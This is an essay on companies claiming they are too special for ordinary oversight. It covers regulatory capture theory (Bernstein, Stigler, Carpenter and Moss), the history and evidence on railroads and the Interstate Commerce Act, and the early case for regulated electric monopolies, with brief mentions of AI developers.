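# Claims that a company is too special for ordinary oversight: railroads, utilities, defense contractors, social media firms and AI developers

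## What does it mean to say a company is too special for ordinary oversight, and how could the claim be tested?

Most American business law applies to companies in general, whatever they make and whatever their founders intended. People hurt by a dangerous product can sue the firm that sold it, and the securities regulator can act against a firm that deceives its investors. Some companies have argued that these general rules do not suit them. Railroads made versions of this argument in the nineteenth century, electric and telephone companies made them early in the twentieth, and defense contractors, social media firms and artificial intelligence (AI) developers have made them since.

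An exceptionalism claim is a company's public claim that it differs in kind from other firms, so the usual oversight does not fit it. Critics of Silicon Valley call the technology industry's version "tech exceptionalism". In *The Myth of Tech Exceptionalism*, Yaël Eisenstat, who worked on election integrity at Facebook in 2018, and the magazine editor Nils Gilman describe it as a myth that people in the industry seldom state outright but widely believe. By their account, the belief is that technology firms mean well and will make things nobody has yet imagined, so harm to a person, a community or even a country is acceptable in return.

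Since the 1950s, many scholars of regulation have argued that industries can turn the agencies that govern them to their own use. An industry might find this easier once it has persuaded everyone that it is unique, which gives these scholars a further reason to be suspicious of such claims. But a company that calls itself different may also mean it, and hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires.

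### Three forms of the claim, and the grounds for it

A company claims exemption when it asks that some law or regulator not apply to it. The general version of this claim is "permissionless innovation", which Eisenstat and Gilman call the central dogma of a generation of entrepreneurs. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, came close to a specific claim when he called the current regulatory system broken and said humanity could not become a spacefaring civilization without major reform.

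A company requests special rules when it asks for a regulator or legal regime made for its industry, often in place of existing law. According to the legal scholar Richard Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), AT&T pressed the states to regulate telephone service because it wanted to end competition among telephone companies. Truckers and airlines backed regulation of their own industries, arguing that unregulated competition was "excessive". Like a claim of exemption, such a request assumes that the general rules were made for other kinds of business, even though the company is volunteering for oversight.

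An appeal to character rests on the good intentions, mission or structure of the company and its leaders. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that theirs was not a conventional company, Facebook's founder wrote in 2012 that his had a social mission, and OpenAI described itself in 2025 as not a normal company. Companies can make such statements without requesting anything, which makes the statements hard to assess, but they can help justify a later request.

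Companies give fairly similar reasons for being different across industries. One is technical necessity. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* (1977) illustrates this with hypothetical examples of ten electric companies competing in one city, all tearing up the same streets to lay their lines, and twenty railroads between two small towns, most of them soon bankrupt. Laying the first track or line is very expensive, but carrying a little more freight or current over it is cheap, so one firm can serve the market at lower cost than several. Economists call this a natural monopoly, and it is the usual reason for giving one company an exclusive territory and regulating its prices.

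National security is another ground for such claims. In the 1960s the United States limited imports of foreign oil, officially to ensure enough domestic supply in a war, and the quotas raised the cost of petroleum products to Americans by $5 billion or more a year. In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well while sending the profits to the Treasury. Other such grounds can be tested the same way, by taking the stated purpose at face value and asking whether the favor the industry received was a sensible way to achieve it.

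Technology firms rely more on the speed of change. They argue that regulators understand cars and chemicals, whose benefits and harms are settled, but cannot write rules in advance for products that do not exist yet. Eisenstat and Gilman note that this argument weighs today's harms against benefits the company promises for later, and since any rule slows the company down, any rule delays those benefits and looks harmful by definition. Appeals to a company's public mission or its leaders' character work in a similar way, because they invite the public to judge the company by what it hopes to do. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a version that did not depend on future benefits when he said that cars kill people but create far more value than they destroy, and that social media is similar. Critics pointed out that governments regulate cars about as heavily as anything on the market.

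Some of these grounds are true, and electricity distribution, for example, does have unusual economics. But being different doesn't determine whether a company should face lighter or stricter rules. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let states regulate industries "affected with a public interest", meaning those essential to society's well-being. Many of these were natural monopolies, and their special status brought them more oversight. A company that cites its uniqueness to argue for lighter rules also needs to explain why being unique justifies less oversight rather than more, and often doesn't.

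### What the company wants to be excused from

Ordinary oversight is the law that binds companies in general. Courts enforce much of it. People injured by a company can sue for damages, antitrust law forbids firms to monopolize a market or collude with rivals, and consumer protection law forbids them to deceive customers. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances and risks. State and federal regulators provide the rest of the oversight. American Heritage sorts regulators into agencies that govern the economics of particular industries, such as the state commissions that oversee gas and electricity, and agencies that police conduct, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Many were created after a scandal or a crash, as the Food and Drug Administration was after Upton Sinclair exposed the meatpacking industry and the Securities and Exchange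 Commission was after the 1929 stock market crash.

Drugs, banks and aircraft all have their own regulators, so a company that wants rules fitted to its industry is asking for something normal. The request deserves a closer look when the new rules would displace existing law, for instance when a federal rule would bar states from making their own (preemption), or when they would let existing firms decide who else may enter the industry.

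### Regulatory capture

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the first sustained account of capture in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. He proposed that regulatory commissions have a life cycle, passing through gestation and youth into a maturity he equated with "devitalization", and ending in an old age of "debility and decline". Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that the biological language is misleading because it suggests that a commission wears out, when Bernstein was describing how regulated firms take it over.

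Barry Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, explains how an industry takes over its regulator. A mass reform movement, such as the farmers who fought for railroad regulation, forces a regulator on an industry. At first the agency serves the movement's members. Then the movement fades, as mass movements do, leaving no organized group to reward politicians for keeping the agency strict. The industry still has as much at stake as before, so the politicians, and eventually the agency, respond to it as the only constituency still paying attention.

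Posner listed the gaps in this account in 1974. It does not explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not prevent its creation, or why only the industry should be able to capture it when customers also have an obvious interest. Nor does it predict which industry an agency will favor when it regulates rivals such as railroads, truckers and barge lines. Bernstein himself had grown cautious by 1961, when he wrote in *The Regulatory Process* that the generalization about industries capturing their regulators gained credence "partly by repetition" and that few in-depth studies of the matter had been published.

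Stigler's 1971 article dropped the idea that regulators start out serving the public and are captured later. "As a rule", he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He treated regulation that plainly burdens an industry as the exception. In his account, an industry may seek four things from the state. The first is cash, such as the $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies that airlines collected through 1968, sometimes without carrying any mail. The others are control over the entry of new rivals, policies that hinder substitutes and help complements (butter producers wish to suppress margarine and encourage bread), and price fixing by the state.

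Control of entry mattered most to Stigler's argument because it explains why industries seldom simply ask for subsidies. Subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money, so established companies have reason to prefer licensing rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then decided which airlines could fly which routes. It had not let a single new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to exceptionalism claims. An exemption usually lowers rivals' costs as well as the company's own, so special rules can be worth more to the company if they also keep competitors out.

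Stigler also tried to test the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from railroads. He reasoned that farmers would want heavy trucks and that the public would tolerate them more where roads were good. He also expected railroads to resist trucks most where rail hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. Limits were indeed looser in states with more farm trucks, longer rail hauls and better roads. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to mean much. Texas and Louisiana protected railroads more openly. They capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad,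 but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

This is decent evidence that railroads influenced truck rules, but weaker evidence for the general claim. Stigler's larger method also has a flaw that later scholars criticized. He held that one should infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects, on the assumption that whoever gained from it had wanted it. But every regulation moves money around, so, as the economist Roger Noll warned, a search for winners and for organizations that represent them is virtually certain to succeed.

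Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, built their definition to close that loophole. Regulation is captured, in their sense, when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The regulation may be a statute or the way an agency applies it. To establish capture, a scholar has to do three things:

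- State a model of the public interest definite enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring the shift about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that a firm had a motive doesn't satisfy the last item, and neither does showing that it ended up better off, since regulators make mistakes and good rules sometimes help good firms. The standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of any American agency to meeting it, but that even there, proof of the industry's action and intent is still hard to find. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but argue that false diagnoses are currently more common.

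Carpenter and Moss draw two distinctions that bear on exceptionalism claims. The first is between strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, and weak capture, where the industry's influence has harmed the public but the regulation is still worth having. Much capture is probably weak, which matters because people who find capture tend to recommend abolishing the regulation. The second is between capture that adds rules and "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation less robust than the legislature or the public interest intended. They mention rulings that federal banking agencies issued in the 1990s and early 2000s to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and thrifts. A successful claim of exemption, if it amounts to capture at all, is corrosive, while a successful request for special rules could be corrosive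 or add to regulation.

Capture can also work through belief. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators come to see the world as the industry does and can hardly picture another approach. This seems the natural way for a company's talk about its uniqueness to change policy. Rebecca Allensworth (2021) argues in *Antitrust's High-Tech Exceptionalism* that this happened in American courts. In her account, judges in the early 2000s were swayed by a prevailing view that digital markets were uniquely dynamic and competitive, and they made exceptions for large technology firms to the antitrust rules on tying one product to another and on dealing with competitors. If she is right, the industry gained and competition suffered. Whether this was capture depends on whether the companies themselves worked to spread the belief, because Carpenter and Moss would not count a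 general shift in the intellectual climate.

### Voluntary restraint, and three hypotheses

Voluntary restraint is a limit that a company sets on itself without legal compulsion and that requires it to give something up. A promise to obey existing law therefore does not qualify, nor does a promise to stay out of a business the company never meant to enter. The company also has to make the sacrifice at some point, so a firm that promises not to use a kind of advertising has shown little until a competitor is making money from it. Good evidence of restraint would be a public commitment, specific enough that an outsider could tell when the company had broken it, and a record of the company keeping it when that required a significant sacrifice.

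Some limits are ambiguous because they burden rivals more than the company that adopts them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and he presumed they now valued the cost of compliance because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted through inertia, or because the public liked it. A company that adopts a costly standard and then asks the government to impose it on everyone is similarly hard to judge, because it could be sincere and also stand to profit.

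There are, roughly, three things an exceptionalism claim might indicate:

- **Real restraint.** The company tells the truth about itself. Its limits should then survive pressure, and it should accept outside enforcement of them, since a company that intends to keep a promise loses little by making it binding.
- **Costless talk.** The claim is decoration. Any company can make it, good or bad, so it predicts nothing about later conduct or later rules, and one would expect the promises to lapse quietly once they pinch.
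- **A means to capture.** The claim is part of an effort to obtain favorable treatment. Oversight should then move toward what the company requested, to its benefit and at a cost to the public, and there should be traces of the company at work on the change.

These can overlap. A company can keep an expensive promise and still secure a rule that shuts out competitors, and talk that was at first only for show can later help it lobby legislators.

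Regulators may also be lenient for reasons other than capture. Clare Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, proposes that well-meaning officials may make poor decisions simply to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of the newspapers. Using data that matched American state utility commissions with the electric utilities they regulated, Leaver soundly rejected capture in favor of this desire to avoid criticism. Weingast looked at how Congress funded regulators in five fields and found tentative support for the idea that an agency can become active again when a mass public takes a renewed interest in it. If so, finding that an agency is docile at one moment proves little about how it became docile or how long that will last, and researchers have to follow the agency over its whole life.

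### Why the hypotheses are hard to test

People write books about railroads and airlines because regulation there went wrong or seemed to, but nobody compiles a list of industries that called themselves special and were then regulated without incident. To someone who reads only about the notorious cases, regulatory capture will seem to follow such claims nearly every time.

In an invented example, ten industries are captured and ten are not, and 9 of the captured industries and 8 of the uncaptured ones made an exceptionalism claim. The claim's strength as evidence of capture is the ratio of these two rates, 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the odds of capture after hearing the claim are the odds beforehand multiplied by that ratio. Someone who thought capture as likely as not would move from 50 percent to about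 53 percent, and someone who started at 20 percent would move to about 22 percent. A historian who studied only the captured industries would find the claim in nine cases out of ten and might well take it for a warning sign, without seeing that it was nearly as common in the uncaptured ones.

Had only 2 of the 10 uncaptured industries made the claim, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and the claim would raise a 20 percent probability of capture to about 53 percent. So most of the evidence that matters is about industries few people write about. In the original invented numbers, three industries did not make the claim, one captured and two not. Silence therefore halves the odds of capture, which makes it stronger evidence than the claim.

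More specific observations can be stronger evidence of capture than the claim itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 6 of the captured industries and only 2 of the uncaptured ones asked the government to limit new entrants. That ratio of 3 would raise a starting guess of 20 percent that an industry is captured to about 43 percent.

Company size also makes it hard to test whether such claims win favorable treatment. Large firms have the staff and public profile to issue grand statements about their purpose, but they also have lobbyists, and legislators who worry about jobs in their districts. A large firm may therefore make the claim and receive favorable treatment for other reasons. Comparing firms of similar size would help, but there are few comparable railroads, telephone systems or social networks that didn't make the claim.

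The last obstacle is that showing a claim led to lighter oversight requires knowing that oversight would have been heavier without it, which no one can observe. Bernstein wrote in 1961 that cause and effect between an agency's policies and the condition of its industry may be extremely difficult to establish. Carpenter and Moss concede that the kind of causal inference a randomized experiment allows is usually impossible here, and ask scholars to say plainly which part of the evidence is missing. Documents can partly make up for this. A letter in which an executive explains why the company wants a commission is much stronger evidence than the fact that the commission later benefited the company.

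The same questions can be put to every industry that has made the claim:

- What did the company say set it apart, and was that true?
- What did it ask for: an exemption, special rules, or only trust?
- What oversight followed, and how did it differ from what other firms faced at the time?
- Who gained from it, and is there any record of the company working for that result?
- Which of the limits that the company set on itself lasted once they became expensive?

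## What did the American railroads claim, and did the commission set over them serve them?

Substantial federal regulation of particular industries began with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 (Carlton and Picker, *Antitrust and Regulation*, 2014). Until the 1960s most historians described the Act as a victory for farmers and merchants over railroad monopolies. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads had wanted the Act, and scholars have since tested his argument against votes in Congress, freight rates and share prices.

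### What the railroads said set them apart

After the Civil War, railroads held privileges that few other businesses had. The federal government gave them more than 100 million acres of public land, and states and towns added loans and bonds. States also let them take private land for their routes without the owner's consent, provided they paid for it. The railroads and their admirers said the companies were building the nation and the help was fair payment for the work. Their opponents said the help had created the railroad monopolies, according to the historian Richard White in *For Tech Giants, a Cautionary Tale From 19th Century Railroads*.

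The companies' managers also argued that railroads were natural monopolies. They could point to Kansas, where in 1886 two companies laid parallel tracks about two miles apart for roughly 200 miles. Charles Francis Adams, president of the Union Pacific, called this the "maddest specimen" of railroad building he had heard of, but the Union Pacific then built into western Kansas too. The managers said that such competition ruined everyone, so rates had to follow the laws of trade and no legislature could set them by statute. They had a point, because most of the cost of a shipment came from loading, unloading and transferring it, so it made little sense to set fair rates by the mile. The lawyer Appleton Morgan opened his defense of the companies, *The People and the Railways* (1888), with remarks by their enemies, including a state senator's promise to hang the railroads first and try them afterwards.

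But unusual costs don't explain all of the railroads' prices. They don't explain why a town with one railroad paid more than a town with two, or why the Northern Pacific raised its rates in 1883 for an Idaho lumber company whose rival reputedly belonged to the Northern Pacific's own executives and investors. The land privilege was also an awkward argument for exemption. A state could take land only for a public use, so a railroad that relied on this power had more or less conceded that its business was partly public.

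The best-known appeal to character came late, in the summer of 1902, when about 147,000 Pennsylvania coal miners were on strike against a group of railroads that controlled about four-fifths of the region's hard coal production. W. F. Clark, a Wilkes-Barre photographer, wrote to George Baer, president of the Philadelphia & Reading Railroad, asking him to settle in a Christian spirit. Baer replied that the laboring man's interests were safe with "the Christian men to whom God in His infinite wisdom" had given control of the country's property. He offered Clark nothing that a miner could enforce or even check. Wynning History's *Divine Right* (2026) reprints both letters. Baer's letter reached the newspapers in August, and when the New York *World* canvassed clergymen across the country, none defended it. President Theodore Roosevelt then forced the operators to negotiate, and the miners won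 a 10 percent raise and a shorter day.

William Henry Vanderbilt, who ran the New York Central and was by his own account the richest man in the world, had become notorious twenty years earlier for nearly the opposite attitude. In October 1882 a reporter asked whether he kept a fast train running for the public's benefit. "The public be damned," Vanderbilt answered, in the version that spread across the country, and added that railroads ran on business principles, not sentiment. The words are probably his, but what prompted them is uncertain. Zimmer (2005), in *Vanderbilt*, a post to a mailing list for scholars of American dialect, traces the New York *Times* report, the letter in which Vanderbilt denied the quotation, and the correspondent's reply that two reporters had heard it.

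American Heritage's *The Public Be Damned* (2026) compares three accounts of Vanderbilt's remark. In one, a reporter barged in on his meal and got the remark while being thrown out. In another, from Vanderbilt's nephew, Vanderbilt was defending his duty to his stockholders. Both witnesses had a reason to shade the story. The man behind the first account edited a newspaper that had turned the story down, and the nephew wanted to protect his uncle. Still, if the fuller versions are roughly right, Vanderbilt was claiming no special virtue and telling the public to expect a business. That makes him a poor example of exceptionalism, unlike Baer, who asked the public to trust him.

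### From advice to rate-setting

The Massachusetts railroad commission, founded in 1869, could investigate, ask for accounts and publish its findings, but it could not set rates. Adams, its leading member before he ran the Union Pacific, expected it to influence the railroads mainly through publicity.

Farm states wanted more than publicity, and in the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Wisconsin and Minnesota set maximum charges by statute or through a commission. People called these the Granger laws, after the farmers' organization that had pressed for railroad regulation. The companies sued, arguing that state price limits took their property. In the leading case, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the state's maximum charges for storing grain in Chicago elevators, and in companion cases it upheld state railroad rates. Chief Justice Morrison Waite told owners who feared abuse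 by legislatures to take their complaint to the voters. The railroads also appealed to the legislatures, with some success. Wisconsin had already repealed its strict law in 1876, and Iowa replaced its own with an advisory commission in 1878.

In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that Illinois could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders, even for the stretch inside the state. The ruling took away much of the power *Munn* had given the states and left most long-distance traffic without any regulator. Congress was already considering two rival bills. A House bill from John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, banned certain practices outright and left enforcement to the courts. A Senate bill from Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, created a commission with some discretion, which the railroads preferred to fixed rules.

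The compromise that President Cleveland signed in February 1887 combined Cullom's commission with two of Reagan's prohibitions. Railroads could no longer agree to divide traffic or revenue among themselves, a practice called pooling. They also could not charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, under similar conditions. The Act also required "reasonable and just" rates and public price lists.

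The Interstate Commerce Commission soon found that these words gave it little power. When it judged a rate unreasonable and tried to name a better one, the federal courts stopped it. One opinion, which OpenJurist reproduces, held that the Constitution allowed the commission neither legislative nor purely judicial power. In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress had given the commission no authority to set rates, and in a second case that year it let railroads cite competition to justify charging more for a short haul than a long one. According to a 2015 Cato Institute article, the commission systematically challenged rates in these years but could not even suspend a rate while investigating it. By 1905 regulation had reached a stalemate.

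Congress strengthened the commission in two steps. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a shipper complained and gave it control of the railroads' bookkeeping. In a speech the next year, excerpted in dwkcommentaries' *President Theodore Roosevelt's "Decoration Day" Speech About the Railroads*, Roosevelt said that every honestly managed railway would gain from federal regulation. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase before it took effect and required the railroad to justify it. It also restored the short-haul rule and extended the commission's authority to telephone companies.

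### The evidence that the railroads wanted it

Kolko argued that railroads, more than farmers or shippers, were the main advocates of federal regulation from 1877 on. In his account, they had formed pools to stop price wars, but the pools kept collapsing because members cheated. State legislatures were also hostile, so the companies turned to the federal government to restrain competition and protect them from the states.

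Some railroad men supported regulation. Albert Fink, who organized the largest railroad pools, wrote in an 1876 letter that he doubted voluntary cooperation would work and that government "supervision and authority" might be needed. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, treats the letter as the start of the industry's drive for regulation. Chauncey Depew, the New York Central's lawyer, recalled in *Fifty-Six Years with the New York Central Railroad*, a chapter of his memoirs, that he had persuaded Vanderbilt to support commissions. Depew thought the only alternative was government ownership, and that a strong commission would protect investors as much as the public. He was writing decades later and may have overstated his foresight.

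The most quoted source is Richard Olney, a Boston railroad lawyer who became attorney general in 1893. In December 1892 he advised Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, against trying to abolish the commission. He wrote that, now that the courts had limited it, the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal" (quoted in The Quotations Page). He added that commissions grow friendlier to business as they age, some sixty years before Bernstein described this pattern as a life cycle.

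This letter is damning, but it supports less than Kolko's readers often take from it. Perkins had wanted the commission abolished, which he would have had little reason to want if the industry already controlled it. Olney credited the courts with making it harmless and did not suggest that anyone had won over the commissioners. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires both intent and effective action by the industry, and the letter is good evidence of intent. The action was mostly litigation, which the railroads won by persuading judges to reject the commission's reading of the statute.

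The text of the Act is a harder problem for Kolko. Fink wanted government to enforce pools, but Congress made pooling illegal. In 1897 the Supreme Court also applied the Sherman Antitrust Act to railroads' agreements on rates, so the railroads faced more legal limits on cooperating ten years after federal regulation began than before it.

### Votes in Congress

In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), Weingast and the economists Thomas Gilligan and William Marshall studied the interests behind the Act. For two House votes, the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's in July 1886 (134 to 104 for Reagan) and final passage in January 1887, they estimated how a member's vote depended on his district's economy. Their measures included the railroad capital invested there, the return on it, and the value of farmland. They concluded that the commission benefited both railroads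 and other groups, notably shippers who sent goods short distances, and so was neither purely a device for railroads nor purely a remedy for abuses.

Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, reanalyzed the same votes and added two scores summarizing each member's whole voting record, including the railroad votes. On the Reagan bill, guessing that every member voted with the majority would be right 56 percent of the time. The district measures raised this to 81 percent and the two scores to 92 percent. Much of the difference came from the South, since members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan by 57 to 4, although House debate had hardly touched on southern routes. Poole and Rosenthal interpreted the vote as part of a long conflict between the South and the big corporations of the North.

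In both votes, members whose districts had more railroad capital or higher railroad profits were less likely to support regulation, even on the final compromise, which Gilligan and his coauthors had expected railroads to favor. This suggests that the companies were not the Act's main sponsors. But a company can oppose a law and still profit from it once it passes, so the votes don't show who gained.

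### Freight rates and share prices

The economist Paul MacAvoy's 1965 book on the eastern railroad cartels measured cheating on their agreed prices, chiefly for grain going from Chicago to New York, according to *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900* (Priest, 2016). His finding that long-haul rates became higher and steadier after 1887 was the main statistical support for the claim that the commission helped sustain the cartels. Thomas Ulen replied that strong demand, among other things, could have made the cartels easier to maintain without any help from the commission. Hardly anyone disputes that short-haul rates fell.

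The short-haul rule could have raised long-haul rates even if no railroad colluded with another. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) worked this out formally in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. In a made-up example, a railroad charges $6 a ton to haul 1,000 tons of through freight, where it has competitors, and 1,000 tons of local freight, where it has none. If it cuts the through rate by 50 cents and wins another 200 tons, it takes in $1,100 on the new freight and gives up $500 on the old, a gain of $600. Under the short-haul rule it has to cut the local rate as well and loses another $500 (ignoring any extra local freight the lower price attracts). That leaves $100, which the cost of hauling the extra 200 tons would probably use up. The same is true for its competitors, so each railroad is slower to start a price war.

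The rule also costs a railroad money directly, because the railroad can no longer charge local customers the full monopoly price. Profits could rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, and theory alone is not enough to determine that.

Gilligan and his coauthors studied monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and one group of coal companies, which represented short-haul shippers. After adjusting for the general market and the state of the economy, they measured unusual gains in October and November 1886, around the *Wabash* decision, and in April and May 1887, when the commission began its work. Over the two periods combined, the railroad groups gained between 2.3 and 13.1 percent and the coal companies 15.8 percent. They put the average gain for railroads at 6.12 percent, worth about $461 million by what they called a crude calculation. The gains were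 no larger for railroads whose cartels had been failing, though those lines had the most to gain from a government that enforced cartels.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. *Wabash* struck down state regulation, so investors may have been welcoming the end of the Granger laws as much as the prospect of a federal law. The coal companies are also a doubtful stand-in for shippers. By 1902 Baer's Reading and a few other railroads controlled most hard coal, and if railroads already owned some of the coal companies in the sample, part of the shippers' gain went to railroads. A revised version of the study found that the commission's early rulings on short hauls reversed some of the railroads' gains, which does not fit a theory based on the short-haul rule.

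*Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager, 1989) followed railroad shares for longer. They rose significantly in response to the Act and fell when court decisions in the 1890s cut the commission's powers, which Prager read as support for Kolko's side. The fall is the stronger evidence, because an industry's shares should rise when courts weaken a hostile regulator. But it is hard to reconcile with Olney's letter. Olney valued the commission because it was weak, while investors apparently thought the railroads were better off when it was stronger. Both could be evidence that the commission served the industry, though probably in different ways.

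All of this work depends on knowing when investors learned the news. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested the method on twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that it had little power to detect effects, because investors had usually anticipated the formal announcements. If so, a failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none, but a positive finding such as Prager's still needs explaining.

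### After 1906

Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) examined the years that least fit Kolko's account. Martin argued that once the commission had real power, it held rates down while wages and the price of materials rose, so the railroads could not raise the capital they needed, which began their long decline.

Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, used share prices to test whether the commission served the railroads. From 1910 to 1917 the commission repeatedly refused the increases that railroads requested, and several of the refusals produced large and statistically significant drops in railroad shares. When the federal government took over the lines in 1917, the shares jumped, though some of that jump probably reflects the government's promise to pay owners roughly their recent average income rather than relief at escaping the commission. The drops are hard to reconcile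 with the idea that the railroads had captured the commission, because an industry that has captured its regulator doesn't usually lose money when the regulator rules on its prices.

### Brakes and couplers

Safety equipment is a better test of voluntary restraint than prices, since nobody expects a company to lower its prices voluntarily. To join two freight cars, a brakeman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, brakemen walked along the roofs of the moving cars and set the brakes by hand. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in 1889 that the men's danger was "as great as that of a soldier in time of war".

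The remedies already existed. George Westinghouse had patented his air brake in 1869, and over the following decades railroads put air brakes on passenger trains without a federal law requiring it. Passengers were customers, and their wrecks made the front page. Freight crews had no such leverage. In 1887 the industry's association of car builders agreed on a standard automatic coupler, but most freight cars still lacked one when Congress acted six years later. White reports that the companies had insisted the equipment was too expensive. A better excuse was that freight cars passed from one company's line to another's, so a railroad that bought new couplers gained little until its neighbors did the same. That was a real obstacle to going first, but it was also a reason to welcome a law that made every railroad switch at once.

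In 1893, by White's figures, 1,567 trainmen died and 18,877 were injured. The Safety Appliance Act of that year required automatic couplers, and enough power-braked cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed, by 1898. The commission later extended the deadline to 1900. The law made coupling safer, according to the commission's accident statistics. More than 400 railroad employees died coupling cars in 1893 and fewer than 200 in 1902, although the workforce had grown by about a third. Coupling injuries fell from about 11,000 to fewer than 3,000. Total employee deaths rose slightly, to nearly 3,000, because the workforce grew and other dangers remained, but each worker's risk of death fell by about a fifth.

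### Answers to the common questions

The railroads were right that their costs were unusual, but this argument did little to exempt them from oversight, because the Supreme Court ruled that their public role justified letting states set their prices.

The railroads' requests changed over time and differed from company to company. In the 1870s most wanted the states to leave them alone. Fink and some others wanted federal regulation with legal pools. The industry did not get that until 1920, when Congress returned the lines to their owners, allowed pooling with the commission's approval and told the commission to set rates that would yield a fair return.

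The oversight that followed was, at least on paper, heavier than anything other industries faced from Washington at the time. For its first two decades the commission could do little about rates, and from 1910 it used its new powers to deny the companies' requests. Short-haul shippers gained from the 1887 Act, and many railroads probably did too in the first few years. There is some evidence that railroad men helped shape the Act, but Congress refused them what they most wanted. On this record, I would not call the commission captured before 1920. Stigler's theory fits better after 1935, when Congress put trucking under the same commission and the commission restricted the entry of new truckers, which benefited the railroads.

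Of the limits the railroads set on themselves, they took most seriously the pools, in which they promised one another not to cut prices. They broke these promises whenever it was profitable. Adams, who had been both a regulator and a railroad president, said that the industry's way of doing business rested on "lying, cheating, and stealing".

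## Why did electric and telephone companies ask to be regulated, and who gained?

Most railroads fought state price controls in the 1870s, but around 1900 some leaders of the electric and telephone industries asked the states to set their prices. They said their business worked best as a monopoly, and they offered to accept price control if public officials also kept competitors out. Most states granted this request for special rules, and some AI developers have since made similar ones.

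### Why one network can be cheaper than two

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 households in a town want electric light. A company has to borrow $2 million to build a power station and run wires past every house. Interest at 5 percent is $100,000 a year, and fuel and service cost another $10 a year per household. One company serving the whole town spends $200,000 a year, or $20 per household. If two companies each build a complete system and sign up half the town, each spends $100,000 on interest and $50,000 on fuel and service, or $30 per household. Together they spend $100,000 a year more than one company would to supply the same light.

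But a company with no competitor could charge $40 if people would pay it, so the argument for granting an exclusive territory is also an argument for controlling prices.

The saving from having only one company shrinks as the market grows. If systems of the same size could serve 100,000 households, service would cost $11 per household with one company and $12 with two. The economist Harold Demsetz raised a more basic objection in 1968, which Geddes summarizes in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*. Several companies can compete for the right to serve a town even if only one should serve it. Bidders who could all provide the service for $20 would push one another's offers down to about that price, and the town would need no commission. This only works if the town can write a good contract and enforce it for decades.

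Electricity generation did favor large companies. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) calculates from census figures that by 1917 a power plant had to produce at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach the lowest cost per unit. That was enough for about 700,000 customers, far more than most cities had.

### Insull's offer

Samuel Insull started out as Thomas Edison's private secretary and by 1898 ran the Chicago Edison Company. On June 7 of that year he addressed the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, as its president. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the speech.

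Insull first addressed the threat that cities would take over the electric companies. He denied that a city could produce electricity as cheaply as managers who had to earn a return on their investment. He also argued that a government can control a private company but is poorly placed to control one it runs itself, because voters can then reform the company only by voting out the party in power.

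Insull said competition was no better, because it frightened investors into charging higher interest, which was the largest part of the cost of electricity. In the invented town, if lenders asked for 7 percent instead of 5, each of the two companies would pay $140,000 in interest and the cost per household would rise from $30 to $38. He added that competitors always merged eventually, leaving customers to pay for both sets of equipment.

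He proposed giving one company "exclusive control of a given territory" and having public bodies fix its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit". The more secure the company's territory, the less it would pay to borrow and the less it would charge. Investors, companies and customers would all gain.

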